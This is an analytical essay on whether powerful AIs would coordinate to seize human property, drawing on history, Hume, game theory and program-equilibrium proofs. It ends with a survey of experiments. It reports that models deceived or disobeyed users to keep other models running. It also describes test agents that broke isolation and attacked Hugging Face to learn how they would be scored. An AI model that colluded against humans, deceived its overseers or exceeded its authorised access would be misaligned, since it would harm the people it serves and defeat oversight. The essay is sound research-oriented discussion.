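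He also argues that those who coordinate much better than others don't necessarily rob them. Amazon is far better at organising than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. But a government stronger than either of them protects the seller, which weakens the comparison, because humans facing a coalition of all the powerful AIs would have no such government to turn to.

Another difficulty for the precedent argument is that it works best among AIs that are poor at coordinating. If AIs could easily make binding promises, they could organise a seizure without much difficulty and also promise not to rob each other afterwards, so each would have little reason to fear being next. If they found such promises difficult, a seizure would be harder to organise and the fear would remain. Assadi accepts something close to this when he says that the argument applies if AIs still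 have to predict each other's conduct from past behaviour.

### Economic loss from insecure property

Even an AI that nobody robs may suffer if the others stop investing. When humans own 1% of wealth, each of the four AIs gains 0.25% of total wealth from the seizure, so it would lose overall if insecurity reduced the value of its original 24.75% by just over 1%. This could happen without a second seizure if the AIs spent more on guarding what they have, or put off building things that somebody might take.

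Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and eliminated private trade. Lenin had expected great success within months, but the economy collapsed and he retreated from the policy within a few years. War had already damaged the economy, so the policy was not the only cause of the collapse.

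However, the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who did the work, and a peasant who expects to lose his grain will plant less. If AIs do the work and humans live on what they own, taking a retired person's shares does not by itself stop any factory. Output falls only if the AIs conclude that their own property is in danger, which is what the precedent argument has to establish.

The removal of the Cherokees from their land is a closer parallel. The tribe had treaties with the federal government and had taken up modern farming, and Andrew Jackson's administration expelled it anyway. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously and the wars against those tribes grew worse. But the distrust he describes was among other possible victims, who could still fight. The AIs would be in the position of white Americans, who went on buying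 land and building on it without much fear that the government would expel them next.

Assadi points out that conquerors have often taken less than everything. The British, for example, left some Indian royal houses with their lands, which the houses kept until 1948. His hardest case is Tasmania, where Europeans in the nineteenth century killed much of the native population in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. He says the settlers had no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and he considers Tasmania the most plausible example of total expropriation that clearly benefited the conquerors. He therefore guesses that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly encountered them.

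How much an AI would lose from general insecurity also depends on how much it buys from others. An AI that made its own chips and electricity could ignore a slump in trade, but one that relied on thousands of suppliers would have good reason to object to anything that made those suppliers nervous.

### Uncertainty about future rank

Retirees are safer than the coalition model predicts, partly because workers expect to retire. A worker who helped rob retirees would be helping to abolish a protection he will need himself. An AI will never become human, but it may well become obsolete, and it would then be in much the same position as humans, with property it could no longer defend.

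*The Market and the Jungle* (Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli, 2026) compares two economies in which people choose their occupations before they learn their rank in power. In the market, people trade for money and a public authority enforces their contracts. In the jungle, chance ranks everyone by power, with every order equally likely, and the stronger decide what the weaker must give up.

The market does at least as well in total because it can compensate people for what they give up. Suppose a machine is worth 10 to one AI and 4 to another. In the jungle the stronger AI takes it, and if each is equally likely to be stronger, the machine produces 7 on average. In the market the AI that values it at 10 can buy it, so it produces 10. Carbajal and colleagues prove that identical individuals do at least as well in the market as in a jungle where they all choose the same occupation. An AI that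 didn't know its future rank would therefore have a reason to want secure property even if nobody ever fought or stopped investing.

AIs would know more than that about their ranks. One that owned most of the world's chips could expect to stay near the top. Carbajal and colleagues leave open whether particular individuals would prefer the jungle, and they note that a group may prefer it if the market shuts its members out of certain occupations. AIs under present law are in a fairly similar position, which gives some independent support to the case for letting them own property.

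The comparison is between two whole economies, but the AIs could try to keep the market for themselves and rob only the humans. The AIs' uncertainty about their future rank helps humans only if robbing humans would weaken a rule that also protects AIs that fall behind. Suppose each of the four AIs has a 10% chance of becoming too weak to defend itself, and a rule protects the property of the weak. If that rule collapsed, each AI would risk losing its holdings, but it could also share in robbing any of the others that fell behind. As before, these losses and gains cancel out on average unless seizures destroy something.

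If a fifth of what the AIs take is destroyed, the collapse of the rule would cost each AI about 0.5% on average, compared with the 0.2% it would gain from robbing the humans. Precedent would then deter an AI if robbing the humans had more than a 40% chance of bringing down the rule. If each AI had a 20% chance of falling behind, a 20% chance of the rule collapsing would be enough to deter it. The wider loss from insecure property would lower these thresholds, perhaps by a lot.

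Uncertainty and economic loss are therefore both necessary. Uncertainty gives every AI a reason to think it could be the victim, and economic loss makes the gamble a bad one on average. Uncertainty seems likely among AIs, since developers keep replacing their systems with better ones and an AI has no guarantee that its successors will share its goals. Economic loss is plausible while AIs depend on trade with one another.

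The link between robbing humans and robbing obsolete AIs is much less certain. An AI that expected to fall behind would want a rule against robbing owners who cannot defend themselves, and humans would benefit if that rule covered every owner. But the AI would be just as safe under a rule that protected only AIs, provided it trusted the others to follow it.

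## How AIs could agree to leave humans out

A rule that protected only AIs would have to come from an agreement among them, and such an agreement could leave humans out to different degrees. Suppose A, B and C settle who may take what, and no human takes part in the talks. There are three ways it could go:

- Humans are protected outsiders. The AIs promise one another to leave human property alone, so if A seizes the city's power supply, it breaks its word to B and C.
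- Humans have no standing. The agreement covers only what AIs own, and any AI may take the power supply.
- The AIs divide up what humans own. If the agreement gives the city to A, C would break it by defending the city.

Only the last two are exclusion, meaning an arrangement among AIs under which harming humans does not count as a breach toward anyone. Leaving humans out of the talks is not enough to exclude them in this sense. In 1896 Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into central Siam, which lay between their colonies. Siam was not a party to the promise, but the promise helped keep the country independent because neither power wanted the other to have it.

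Which of these the AIs choose may depend on how much a contest would cost them. Suppose the city is worth 12, and each of three equal AIs has a one-third chance of winning a race for it. If racing costs each AI 3, each expects to gain only 1 without a rule, but 4 if they divide the city equally in advance. An agreement that gives humans no standing is therefore likely to become an agreement to divide their property. If racing costs each AI 5, and they can neither divide the city nor trust the winner to compensate the losers, each expects to lose 1 by racing and would rather leave the city alone.

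### Hume's powerless creatures

The classic argument that the powerless have no claim to justice comes from David Hume's *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagined rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and the creatures could own only what people let them keep.

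Hume's reason is that justice exists because it is useful. Property rules keep the peace among people who could otherwise hurt each other, but they aren't needed to keep the peace with creatures that can't hurt anyone. The city's people would be worse off than Hume's creatures, because AIs that did not care about humans would not treat them gently either.

But Hume treats the strong as a single party. He says that no inconvenience ever results when they use their power over the weak, and the protective argument denies this. If B and C stop trading with A because of what it did to the city, A suffers an inconvenience, so a rule protecting the city is useful by Hume's own test.

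Philosophers still disagree about whether a theory like Hume's can protect people who contribute nothing to others. Peter Vanderschraaf modeled how helping such people can be a convention. Robert Sugden replied, in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, that this convention does not benefit everyone, so for Hume it creates duties of humanity but not of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the complaint that such theories cannot protect the vulnerable from the complaint that they do not guarantee protection. One possible example of protection is enough to answer the first complaint. The second is the serious one for the city, because AIs could make a convention of sparing it, but their interests would not require it.

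### Reading each other's minds

AIs would have less need to judge each other by how they treat humans if they could predict each other's conduct directly through mutual inspection. This means examining each other's code, reasoning or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that an AI might be able to look inside another's mind to check whether it will steal from it, rather than having to guess.

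How much this matters depends on how good the inspection is. Suppose B starts with its original beliefs about whether A is a keeper, an opportunist or a discriminating type. Suppose also that a weak inspection catches 60% of opportunists and wrongly fails 20% of other AIs, that a strong one catches 95% and wrongly fails 5%, and that these errors are unrelated to how an AI treats humans. The table gives B's estimate of the chance that A will betray it.

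| Inspection | Before A affects the city | After harm to humans | After good treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 40.6% | 12.2% |
| A passed a weak one | 20.0% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| A passed a strong one | 6.9% | 8.1% | 5.4% |

Under the earlier terms, B stopped dealing with A once it estimated the risk of betrayal at more than 40%. Robbing the city pushes B's estimate above that threshold if A has not been inspected, but not if A has passed even a weak inspection. After a weak inspection, A's treatment of the city is still useful evidence, since an AI with more to lose might accept a 9% risk of betrayal but not a 27% risk. After a strong inspection, A's treatment of the city has almost no value as evidence.

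Humans could not take part in such an agreement because they could not interpret the evidence an AI showed them about its mind. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000 without being able to tell whether it works. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer needs to be at least 80% sure that it works. A clever salesman will be honest with a mechanic and sell the broken cars to everyone else. An AI could offer humans tools for checking its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. Even a sincere promise from a young AI might not bind the far more capable system it later became.

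An AI like this salesman is a discriminating type. The hen-and-eggs reply showed only that such a type was possible, but the car example gives a reason to expect it to be common, because an AI benefits from being honest with partners who can check. However, such an AI treats others differently depending on whether they can inspect it. If B might one day fall behind and lose that ability, it has some reason to worry about an A that cheats those who can't inspect it.

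Guive Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like formally verified software. He isn't sure that sharing weights would give AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

The comparison with brains seems to understate how well B could inspect A, because B could run a copy of A thousands of times. If A would betray a partner in 1% of situations of some kind, 1,000 simulated cases would almost certainly reveal it, unless A recognised the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to read.

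AIs may not want to show rivals their code and values, though. Reay (2018) points out in *Believable Promises* that competitors have good reason to hide them. If B knows that A will bid exactly $100 for a contract, B can win it by bidding $99. Reay imagines a monitoring program that would examine an AI without letting its rivals watch, and proposes spreading the computation over many machines to make spying harder. The program could limit its report to whether A would keep its agreements, but A and B would both have to trust the program. Such partial inspection seems more likely than complete openness, and an AI's conduct toward humans would then still give other AIs some evidence about whether to trust it.

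### Programs that cooperate on proof

Even if B knows what A is like, the two may not be able to cooperate. If they will meet only once and each would gain by betraying the other, both may expect betrayal. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs can cooperate even then if they can read each other's source code.

Cooperation that depends on programs being exact copies of each other is fragile, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other betray it. Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also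 express facts about programs.

Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. What rescues them is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It says that if the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. S would then be true.
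3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, and the axioms are strong enough to prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

Humans have no source code to show an AI and could not carry out such a search on the AI's code. Levine warns in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that AIs that are transparent to one another might collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans could neither match nor detect.

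FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever anyone does to it. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would betray DefectBot, a program that always betrays. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot betrays it and gets 5 under the payoffs used earlier, while FairBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues defend this choice by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could be said to cooperate by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would repay it by infecting their friends.

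PrudentBot applies Hume's reasoning, and the people of the city are in CooperateBot's position. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, which is a bad sign for those people. FairBot could work out from PrudentBot's code how PrudentBot treats the helpless, but it only needs a proof that PrudentBot will cooperate with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues note that a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code. For example, a program called a guard could cooperate only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate both with the guard and with CooperateBot. Guards would cooperate with each other, with FairBot and with CooperateBot, but a guard and PrudentBot would defect against each other. An AI that was going to meet n guards and one CooperateBot would get n + 5 by running PrudentBot and 3n + 3 by running FairBot, so FairBot would be the better choice if there were at least two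 guards.

But a guard scores only 1 against PrudentBot, while FairBot scores 3. An AI with no interest in humans would rather run FairBot and leave the guarding to others, so the free-rider problem returns. When AIs can prove whether others will cooperate, an AI's treatment of humans doesn't affect the outcome unless someone makes cooperation depend on it.

All this is far from a working treaty. Barasz and colleagues call their setup artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations. The 2016 paper proves a version for programs with limited searches, but Levine lists the required length of those searches as an open problem. He also describes programs that simulate each other instead. Each has a small chance of acting without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. With a 5% chance, the chain would average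 20 levels.

Barasz and colleagues also leave open how three programs would divide a fixed prize by majority vote, a problem close to dividing up human property. Suppose A, B and C each expect 4 out of 12. A and B can agree to take 6 each. C can then offer B 7 and keep 5, and A can respond by offering C 6. Whatever the split, two of them can do better by changing it. An obvious division, such as equal shares, might stop the haggling, but the proofs don't provide one.

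### A successor that both sides trust

A and B might avoid having to trust each other by jointly building a third AI that both trust. If Anyone Builds It suggests that they could hand over their power to it gradually. The third AI might pursue a weighted mixture of A's and B's goals.

Humans could not join the agreement on equal terms. They are not skilled enough to design a trustworthy mind themselves, or to tell which of the AIs' designs would cheat them. They would also need to specify human values precisely enough to build them into a mind.

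If the plan worked, conduct toward humans would matter even less than it would under inspection or proof, because no separate AIs would remain to judge one another. The AIs would have agreed to end their parity. What happened to the city would then depend on the goals the successor's builders had given it.

Those goals could still include something for humans. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which the leading AI company has two rivals only a month behind it. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, with the rest going through human companies and markets. Humans would be at least protected outsiders under such a treaty, but at least one of the builders has to want that outcome or gain from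 it.

Assadi's objection that one party could hide a back door is stronger than the gradual handover makes it seem. Suppose A and B have 50 units of power each and transfer them to a successor 1 unit at a time. If the successor misbehaves at once, each loses very little. But a successor with a back door could behave well until each had transferred 26 units, when it would hold 52 against their remaining 48. Assadi adds that less sophisticated parties may be unable to design or inspect such a successor properly. Humans would have this problem, and so would weaker AIs.

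Even an honest successor might not deliver what an AI expected. Reay worries that later deals will reduce what earlier ones promised. An AI promised 10 units on the assumption that five AIs will sign up might instead get 50/N, where N is the number that sign. With ten signatories it would get only 5, and anyone who created extra AIs to sign could shrink everyone else's share. Gatlen, replying to the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects advanced AIs to worry about whether a successor would share their values. He finds cooperation between the rival AIs in that scenario implausible, partly because they are so unequal in power. That reason would not apply to equally powerful AIs, though they would still face the difficulty of negotiating.

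### Thinking alike and talking faster

AIs might also cooperate without reading each other's code, because they reason in similar ways. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. If A and C are sure to reach the same decision, they will either both cooperate or both betray, and each prefers that both cooperate. Some people expect AIs to become more alike as they improve, since the best way to reach a given goal does not depend on which AI is looking for it.

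A doesn't need to be nearly certain that C will choose as it does. If A thinks C's choice will match its own with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and betraying is worth q + 5(1−q), so A cooperates if q is at least 5/7, or about 71%. This assumes that A treats its own choice as evidence of C's, which many decision theorists reject. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, to say the least, that knowing about similar abilities is enough for cooperation. AIs that get better at reasoning about how to reach goals may also still differ in what they want and how much risk they accept.

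AIs would leave humans out because human decisions would not closely follow an AI's reasoning. If q were 50% for a human, A would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from betraying. C would also learn little about A from how A treated the city, because C would already have predicted A's conduct by working out what it would do in A's place.

A simpler advantage is that AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with humans. Suppose the people of the city ask B for protection. They can offer only their work, worth 1 unit per period, while A would gain 3 units per period from the seizure and could offer B up to that much to stay out. A and B might exchange thousands of messages between two meetings with the city, so A would probably hear of the city's offer and beat it. The city's best hope would be that B feared what A might do with the extra electricity.

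### Why the bargain might fail

Assadi's doubts about coordination rest on bargaining theory, which Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses to study conflict between AIs and humans. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units. The winner of a war would take all 100, but each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the first side has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from war and the other expects 30, so both would accept any split that gave the first side between 50 and 70. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no split of 100 units can give both sides that much.

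Such failures could keep AIs from agreeing to exclude humans. They are less comforting when we read Goldstein alongside Assadi, because Goldstein thinks information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. Humans find AI capabilities hard to measure, and a bargain struck this year may not hold if the AIs are far stronger next year. The two sides may also lack comparable targets that each could agree not to attack. Two countries can agree not to bomb each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities. Two AIs, however, could easily agree not to delete each other's weights.

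Humans benefit from bargaining problems only if those problems hamper agreements among AIs more than agreements with humans, and most of the reasons given here point the other way. (Goldstein deals with AIs of roughly human-level power. He says that his kind of model stops applying when one side is as weak as ants under a person's foot, so it covers the approach to the hard case better than the hard case itself.)

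### Where the AIs would draw the line

AIs that robbed humans would want to be sure that they would not be robbed next. The clear line between AIs and humans would help them in two ways. Each AI could expect others to join in without having to recruit them, which would reduce the risk of exposure. Afterwards, everyone could treat the seizure as a special case, because no equally obvious line would divide the remaining owners.

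The second effect could matter a lot. In the earlier case, where each seizure destroyed a fifth of the loot, fear of setting a precedent deterred the AIs only if one seizure made a second at least 16 percentage points more likely. If AIs and humans shared firms and property, and some owners were part human and part AI, one seizure might raise the chance of another by 30 points, because nobody could say where the seizures would stop. If a clear boundary separated humans from AIs, it might raise the chance by only 2 points.

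Ties between AIs and humans would blur the line between the two groups. Hume gives an example of this in the same passage as his powerless creatures. He says men are strong enough when united to keep women in subjection, but women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in society's rights. Goldstein proposes letting AIs join human political institutions, which would blur the line, but also giving AIs their own territory, which would sharpen it. Separate territory might help two equal sides agree on limits to war, but when one side is much weaker, the danger of a sharper line seems to outweigh that benefit.

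Assadi treats the question as a choice of focal point. His case for property rights works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by abandoning the existing system for another that everyone could recognise. He considers three alternatives, in which property belongs to a single AI, to those best at coordinating, or to all AIs and nobody else.

He thinks a single owner is unlikely because one AI would have to pull ahead suddenly. But several AIs could also create a single owner by building a successor together, without any of them pulling ahead, so a single owner is more plausible than his estimate of a sudden takeoff suggests.

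Assadi argues against a rule that favours the best coordinators. Besides his example of Amazon and the ice cream seller, he cites Katja Grace's explanation that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants could clean pipes for us if we could ask them to. AIs can talk to humans, so Assadi thinks this barrier does not apply. But trading also involves checking promises and responding to broken ones, which an ant couldn't do even if it could talk.

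He adds that this line would be hard to use if AIs varied widely in skill. But that variation would protect humans only if some AIs were close to the human level. If AIs scored between 40 and 100 on some scale of coordination and humans scored 5, the widest gap would still lie between humans and the weakest AI. Older models that kept running and owned property might fill that gap.

Assadi responds to the idea of a rule for AIs alone by arguing that most natural divisions in the world don't lead to war, and those that do seldom lead to extermination. He also asks why the sides should be AIs and humans rather than mixed coalitions. The culture of present AIs doesn't seem alien to him, and he finds their values closer to his own than the average person's are. However, past divisions are weaker evidence than they look, because in most of them each side could hurt the other, whereas seizing the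 city's power supply would hardly be a war.

*If Anyone Builds It* describes an opposite case, a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans there to end up in control regardless of the law. But the mice couldn't understand a contract or work for anyone, while humans could do both for at least part of the transition.

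The law may separate AIs from humans. Assadi warns that denying AIs rights would make a coalition of all AIs an obvious focal point, and he compares their position to that of slaves. In 1804, after the Haitian revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti, whether or not they had owned slaves.

### Rivals who divided continents

People who expect AIs to exclude humans often compare them to the European powers, which fought one another for centuries yet divided much of the Americas, Asia and Africa among themselves. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, the European powers and the United States agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Ethiopia, one of the few African states to stay independent, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, partly with rifles from European suppliers, so rivalry among the European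 powers did help a people who could fight.

The powers at Berlin also promised one another to look after the welfare of the native peoples, which formally made those peoples protected outsiders. King Leopold II of Belgium then ran the Congo through forced labour and terror. The other signatories did little for well over a decade, until a public campaign put pressure on them, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. The campaigners could cite the promise, but they acted out of sympathy, which A, B and C do not have.

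*If Anyone Builds It* explains the broken treaties with Native Americans as what happens in the last round of a repeated game. Once a tribe could no longer retaliate, the colonisers had no future dealings with it to protect, and any damage they expected to their reputation with others did not stop them. Choosing one strong ally was risky too. The British East India Company helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler, but the Company soon ruled Bengal itself.

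Assadi reads the colonial record more hopefully. He says that even the Mongols and the conquistadors, like the British in India, did not take everything. In his view, the further a people lagged behind their conquerors in technology and organisation, the more they lost. He treats Tasmania as the extreme case, because rising seas had cut the island off some 12,000 years before colonisation.

If he is right about the pattern, it is a bad sign for humans, who could be further behind advanced AIs than any colonised people was behind its conquerors. The British in India also needed farmers and taxpayers, but in the hard case AIs would need neither.

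The Cherokee case is a bigger problem for the protective argument than Assadi acknowledges. By his account, the Cherokee had taken up modern farming under Thomas Jefferson's policy, which aimed to reduce the land that tribes needed. Andrew Jackson abandoned that policy, partly out of racist ideology and partly because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. If the removal harmed Americans as much as Assadi argues, the prospect of that harm did not prevent it. The law did not prevent it either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, and soldiers still drove out most of the people who lived there in 1838.

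Several features of these cases could recur among AIs. The colonisers had diplomats and treaties to settle disputes with one another, and the people they colonised had little access to either. Promises to outsiders tended to last only while the outsiders could resist, and everyone could see who the outsiders were.

The largest difference between AIs and settlers from overseas is that people build AIs, train them on human writing and put them to work in human organisations. Assadi's hopes rest largely on this difference. Gradual contact gives humans time to form ties that a seizure would break. Those ties may not be enough to protect humans, because the Cherokee had traded and intermarried with settlers for generations before they were forced off their land.

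## What today's AI systems show

Researchers can begin to check Assadi's hopes against the behavior of today's AI systems, but no published experiment seems to test the whole argument that AIs' concern for their reputations would protect humans. Such an experiment would need several AIs with separate interests. One would harm humans, and the others would decide whether to keep dealing with it. Each existing study bears on one part of the argument, and nearly all use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

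### How models judge a refusal to help

B and C can shun A only if they think worse of an AI that does harm. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) studied how 21 language models form such opinions, using 43,200 short examples. In each example, one person either gives up something, such as money or food, to help another, or refuses. The model is given its existing opinion of the person in need, good or bad, and then rates the person who helped or refused as good or bad.

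When the person in need was good, 20 of the 21 models generally agreed that helping was good and refusing was bad. They disagreed about how to treat a bad person. Game theorists distinguish four main rules for this case. Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each rule would produce in a population of 100 whose members shared their opinions of one another.

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation in the simulation |
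|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models mixed image scoring with simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

This makes a boycott of A harder to sustain. Kandori's labels worked because an AI lost its good standing by dealing with an offender. Suppose that the AIs regard trade as a kind of help and that, as before, B earns 1 per period from A and 3 from its other partners. Under stern judging, B would lose the 3 by trading with A, so it refuses. Under simple standing, B keeps its good standing whatever it does, so it trades with A for the extra 1. Under image scoring, B would lose its good standing by refusing, so the rule protects A.

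A weakness of stern judging is that it depends on everyone having the same information. When members of the simulated population formed their opinions privately, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgments fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cruder judgments, which were close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount of cooperation.

Pires and colleagues also told some models that their ratings could influence other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring. A developer that trained its model to promote cooperation might therefore unintentionally make it worse at joining boycotts.

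Boycotts usually involve more than two parties, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the question to groups. Two language models again approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all refusals, although they had been told to consider every consequence for payoffs and reputations. Even after the researchers explained that refusing can sometimes be acceptable and that the aim was to find norms that resist free riders, the models only occasionally let good players stop cooperating when the group contained one bad member.

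In all these tests the models were rating strangers and had nothing to gain or lose. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) comes closer to the position of B and C, because its agents look after their own interests. They play repeated games in which each can give something up to help another, and they write messages about one another's conduct. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip could sustain cooperation when the agents read each other's messages before deciding what to do. That supports the claim that reputation can work among AIs, but the reputations came from how the agents treated one another, and no one in the game was in the position of the city.

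### Human victims and AI victims

None of these studies appears to compare harm to a human with harm to an AI. But Pires and colleagues used examples that varied people's gender and cultural background, and nearly all the models' ratings shifted with them. The ratings would probably also depend on whether the victim was a human or an AI.

Other experiments do compare how models treat humans and AIs, but they test how a model would act itself, not how it would judge another AI. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gave ten models a series of dilemmas and ranked the values their choices favoured. Truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher on average when the choice affected an AI than when it affected a human, and communication ranked 6.3 places higher. More capable models ranked their values more similarly in the two cases. If this pattern continued, AIs might come to treat humans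 and AIs more alike, though ten models are too few to establish the trend.

*ABHBench* (2026) adapts the trolley problem, a puzzle about sacrificing one life to save others. In the basic version, an android must decide whether to sacrifice one android to save a human. Other versions replace the human with intelligence that could save human lives. Models readily sacrificed the android in two versions but stopped giving humans priority in another. If an AI's priorities were this unstable, its rivals would struggle to predict its behavior in one case from its behavior in another.

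*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same line in a less dramatic setting. Nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, sometimes for themselves, sometimes for a human and sometimes for another AI. A model that compared only the averages would stop gambling once the sure amount passed about 9.5, and a more cautious model would stop earlier.

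| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between the three beneficiaries, and each was at least as cautious for the human as for either of the others. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction.

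The models may have been careful with a human's tokens without being concerned for humans, because they had to estimate what the beneficiary would want and people tend to dislike risk. Still, five of the models treated humans as a separate kind of client in a game with almost no other content. They can therefore already make the distinction that AIs would need in order to exclude humans, although in this experiment they used it, if anything, in humans' favour.

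### Whether models side with other AIs

AIs could exclude humans more easily if they already preferred dealing with one another. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked language models to choose between items such as products and scientific papers, using descriptions written by humans or by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the items described by GPT. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents with this bias could marginalize human workers in the economy.

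*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-examines the same data, reports no detectable extra preference among models for their own writing. Models may prefer AI writing because they have similar tastes in prose, not because they are loyal to AIs. If so, a person who asked a chatbot to write her advertisement would get the same advantage as an AI. The bias could still hurt the people of the city if they wrote their own appeal to B for protection, but it is weak evidence about whether B would care that A had robbed them.

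A more direct test would be to tell a model that its partner is a human or an AI and see whether it plays differently. The closest experiments did this with people instead. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against partners introduced as a human, a simple rule-based program or a language model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) paid people to play a guessing game in which perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. Those who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. People evidently treat the label as evidence about a partner, but to assess the protective argument we would need to know whether B does too.

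The most alarming results show models protecting each other from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested sometimes misled or disobeyed their users to keep another model running, although nobody had asked them to. In some conditions they did so up to 99% of the time. They more often protected models that had cooperated well with them in the past, but they also protected some that had been uncooperative.

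This behaviour has several possible explanations besides the beginning of an alliance of AIs against humans. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, does not know what causes it. The models might be playing a role, copying patterns in their training data or applying what they learned about avoiding harm too broadly. Song also told Kahn that her team had not yet studied whether models would do the same for a human employee who was about to lose their job.

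An online replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, has since tried this by replacing the AI colleague with a human who would be fired after a low score, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, it found no significant difference between how far the models went to protect the human and how far they went to protect the AI. It concludes that the behaviour does not appear to be loyalty to other AIs in particular.

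That is probably the best evidence so far on whether models favour other AIs, and it is mildly reassuring but limited. The replication's standard sample was 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and colleague. If a model misbehaved in about half of its runs, a single comparison of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderate preference for AIs.

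The result about past cooperation is also relevant to reputation, because the models treated a colleague better if its record was good, as B is supposed to do. But that record described how the colleague had worked with the model itself, whereas B would have to react to how A had treated somebody else.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how the test would be scored.

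OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Most of the other 500 agents probably stayed out of the attack because they were inactive while it was growing, not on principle. Of the 533 agents that were active on the message board at the time, over 90% quickly joined in, so at most about 50 saw the attack under way and did not join.

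Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. These doubts seldom changed what they did:

- One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using its unauthorised access.
- A third asked the group whether it could email a real person to request data. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering, and the third complied.

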